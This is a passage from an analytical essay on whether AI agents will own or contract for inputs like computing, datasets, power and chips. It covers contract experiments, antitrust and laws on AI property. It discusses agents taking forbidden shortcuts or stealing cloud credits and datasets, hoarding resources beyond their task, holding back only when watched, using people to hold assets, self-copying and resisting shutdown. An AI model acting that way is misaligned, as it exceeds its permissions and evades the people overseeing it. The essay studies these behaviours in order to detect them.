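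This forecast reverses if the agent will soon be unable to leave its provider. *The Headless Firm* accepts that AI makes it cheaper to deal with other firms, but points out that stored records and switching costs can still tie a system together. If the agent expects a provider to raise its prices by 30,000 dollars a year once the shop's records are stuck there, owning computers saves 15,000 dollars a year and soon repays the 40,000 set-up cost. The agent has to act before the records are stuck, because moving to its own computers later would be just as hard as moving to another provider. A long fixed-price contract might protect it more cheaply.

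Suppose the agent needs a custom dataset, such as labelled recordings of faults in one factory's machines. Careful work costs the supplier 30,000 dollars and produces a dataset worth 70,000 to the agent's principal. Careless work costs 5,000 and produces one worth 20,000. Neither dataset is worth anything to anyone else. The forecast is that the agent will use a contract that gives it the option to buy the dataset for 40,000 after testing it, with no later bargaining. The supplier would earn 10,000 by working carefully and lose 5,000 by working carelessly, because the agent would not buy the careless version. The principal would gain 30,000, compared with 25,000 if an in-house team could do the same work for 45,000.

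This forecast reverses if the agent can't tell careful work from careless work before it pays. The supplier would then do careless work and earn 35,000, so the agent would refuse to sign and have the dataset made in-house. Testing a dataset before paying is awkward because an agent that inspects it may be able to copy it. The two sides could ask a third party to run the test, or the supplier could release a random sample first.

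Dedicated power is the most difficult of the three to forecast. Suppose a company asks its agent to secure electricity for a data centre where the grid has no spare capacity. Under an ordinary contract, delays and disputes would cost the company 12 million dollars a year. Adding penalties for late delivery would recover 9 million of that. Owning the power plant would cost 7 million a year more than contracting, plus 30 million to buy the plant and later sell it. The forecast is that the agent will choose a long contract with penalties, because ownership would prevent only the remaining 3 million of losses a year.

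If no supplier accepts the penalties, ownership gains 5 million a year and pays for itself after six years. An agent should then buy the plant if it is planning for ten years, but not if it is planning for four. Most of the power companies in Joskow's coal studies protected very specific investments without buying a mine, which is a reason to start from the contract.

The forecast for dedicated chip capacity is also that the agent will sign a contract, in this case to reserve part of a factory's output, because a factory can serve many customers and few buyers could run one. The forecast would change if suppliers broke their reservations whenever another buyer offered more. Even then, the agent would be more likely to stockpile chips or buy a stake in the supplier than to build a factory.

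The easiest inputs to steal are those that an agent would otherwise rent or buy. An agent with access to a company's systems might move cloud credits or copy a dataset in seconds, while a power plant is much harder to seize. In the office-task experiments, blocking the approved procedure made agents far more likely to use a forbidden shortcut. If the online shop's agent suddenly lost its cloud account, it might therefore switch from buying standard computing to stealing it, without first trying to buy its own computers.

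### What rival theories predict

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 units a year. An agent's principal needs 60 of them, and a competing firm needs the other 40. If the agent gains control of some of this capacity, it may be trying to save on transaction costs, weaken the competitor, or gather resources because they help with almost any goal.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong form of the last explanation, in which even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π would have reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. Neither 60 nor 100 units would be a natural stopping point for such an agent.

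| Event | Saving on transaction costs | Foreclosure | Strong instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker offers a reliable contract for 60 units | Signs | Refuses, or demands exclusivity | Signs, then seeks more |
| The agent has 40 units to spare | Sells to anyone who pays enough | Sells to anyone except the competitor | Keeps them, or trades them for something more useful |
| Several new chipmakers open | Relies more on buying | Gives up, unless it can tie up the new capacity too | Acquires capacity from them as well |
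| The competitor closes | Changes little | Stops paying for the extra 40 units | Keeps acquiring |
| The principal's project ends | Sells or cancels | Sells or cancels | Tries to keep control |

The best test of instrumental convergence is whether the agent keeps the chips after the project ends, when its task no longer explains why it would hold them. Refusing to sell to the competitor is better evidence of foreclosure than of instrumental convergence. An agent that wants resources in general might sell its spare chips, since money is also useful for almost any goal.

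Restraint is harder to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues cite a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current AI systems, probably because the systems were not sophisticated enough. If forecasters explained every case of restraint this way, nothing could count against the strong thesis. A fairer test would use agents that have already shown they can find, finance and run an extra source. If those agents had the money and permission to continue but stopped at 60 units, the strong thesis would be wrong about them, unless they held back because they knew someone was watching.

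### Signs to look for

An exclusive option stops the supplier from selling an input to anyone else until the holder decides whether to buy. It can reserve a supplier's whole output for a small fraction of the price of buying the supplier. An agent that only fears a shortage needs an option only on the amount it expects to use, so paying more for exclusivity suggests that it wants to exclude others. The agent may also have an innocent reason, such as protecting a secret design that the supplier would otherwise use for competitors.

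A stake in a supplier can be an early sign that the holder will buy control. General Motors and Alphabet each owned part of a supplier before buying control of it. The size of a stake matters less than the rights attached to it, such as the right to veto new customers or see their orders. A stake without such rights may just be a way to finance a new plant.

To recognise purchases beyond foreseeable need, an observer must have a forecast of that need made before the purchase. A principal could require its agent to record this forecast before each purchase. Some excess is normal, because power plants come in fixed sizes and growing companies buy ahead. An agent that keeps raising its forecasts to match what it has already bought is more suspicious.

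An owner's refusal to resell an input is a useful sign only when the input is plentiful, and even then the owner may have a genuine security reason to refuse. Zhang and Xu note that a website's technical block on AI agents can both protect safety and shut out competitors. An observer could check whether the owner serves buyers who pose the same security risk but don't compete with it.

A single sign is usually weak evidence. In an invented example, one in ten agents that buy capacity are hoarding it, and 60 per cent of hoarders buy far more than they forecast, compared with 10 per cent of other agents. An agent that does this has a 40 per cent chance of being a hoarder. If half of hoarders also refuse to resell, compared with 5 per cent of others, seeing both signs raises the chance to 87 per cent. That last figure assumes that the signs are independent within each group, but an honest agent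 that fears a shortage might show both, which would make the true chance lower.

With AI agents, an observer should also check whether the company could operate the input without the agent, for instance whether anyone else has the passwords.

### Enforceable contracts for agents

Agents have less reason to own a source if they can rely on contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested such contracts with pairs of AI agents that had to cross a board of coloured squares. Each move used up a chip of the square's colour, and each agent lacked one of the colours. The agents could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but could break the promise. When they could write contracts that a program enforced, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

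On boards where each agent needed the other, agents did worse with a contract in ordinary language than with no contract. Both agents reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a contract in code. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as those in code, but agents that had signed them made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. When these agents refused a trade, they usually gave the contract as the reason. The models were older ones such as GPT-4.1, and each played only against a copy of itself.

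A program can also enforce the wrong agreement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent could fulfil every clause and still deliver a useless trip. The paper suggests using other AI agents to draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for bad outcomes the contract would allow.

Uncertainty also makes contracts harder to write. In one highly uncertain version of the catering simulation by Sajja and colleagues, only three of nine model pairings negotiated a contract that benefited both sides. Tomašev and colleagues recommend clauses that let the parties renegotiate after unforeseen outside events. But in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, allowing renegotiation removed all protection for the investment. A safer clause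 would let the parties renegotiate the price only after an event that neither side controls and an outsider can confirm, such as a power cut.

### Several suppliers

A government could fund a second supplier or require providers to let customers leave easily. Either would weaken hold-up and make foreclosure more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to replace a supplier mid-task if its work gets worse, which requires another available supplier.

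Switching can become too easy, however. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents may search and switch constantly, and that this "hyper-switching" could destabilise markets that would otherwise settle into cooperation. A supplier that spends 8 adapting its service for a customer and earns 2 a month from the result needs that customer to stay at least four months to break even. If agents leave whenever they find a slightly better price, suppliers will stop adapting their services, and an agent that needs a specialised input may have to make its own.

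Having several suppliers also doesn't guarantee competition. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence of this from German petrol stations. They add that a company selling AI agents to many firms could profit by designing them to support high prices. Suppliers that run on the same model might fail together, so a second supplier would give little protection against a shortage.

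### Limits on what agents may own

If AI agents can't own property, they can't lawfully build up assets in their own names. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that legislatures in at least nine American states have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. The article calls such laws premature and too categorical.

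The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) describes a bill that would stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky state representative plans a bill under which AI could not count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability.

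These laws would barely change the forecast for an agent that works for a company, because the company can still own whatever the agent buys. They would matter more for an agent with its own goals, because they would give it more reason to take inputs. Such an agent might also persuade people to hold assets for it, which would be harder to detect than owning them in its own name. Ohio's ban on AI liability would also rule out letting agents own assets that a court could seize if the agents broke a contract.

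Salib and Goldstein favour a narrower limit. They would let AI systems own property and make contracts, but not give them rights to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. An AI system can copy itself far faster than people can have children, and many coordinated copies might no longer have a reason to keep the peace.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to some experts' fear that giving AI systems any rights would outlaw the off-switch. It argues that a temporary shutdown could remain legal, and that filing papers to switch off a cooperative system may be easier than switching off one that resists. This argument is good only if having rights makes the system cooperate.

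### Merger review

Competition authorities can examine a purchase before the buyer gains control, when it is easiest to stop. Hart and Tirole's work suggests they should look hardest at purchases of suppliers that have been serving many firms. The prospect of review would make foreclosure less attractive without affecting most ordinary buying.

A strict review could also block mergers that prevent hold-up or lower prices. Laws that kept refiners from owning petrol stations seem to have made petrol more expensive. A slow review could be almost as harmful as blocking the merger when a buyer needs a power plant and a data centre to open at the same time.

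A review limited to purchases would miss a lease like US Steel's, or a reservation of most of a chipmaker's output. An AI agent could also buy ten suppliers with 4 per cent of the market each, none of them large enough to attract attention, and end up with 40 per cent. Authorities could add up an agent's purchases, leases and long reservations of the same input, though this would require many companies to disclose ordinary supply contracts.

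Agents that belong to different companies might divide a market without a merger. Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring groups of agents as they trade, under published rules on who may act, what gets recorded and which actions bring penalties. Such a system could catch a series of small purchases or a shared refusal to supply someone. But whoever ran it would decide which purchases to allow, so a large company running it could use the rules to keep competitors from getting the inputs they need.
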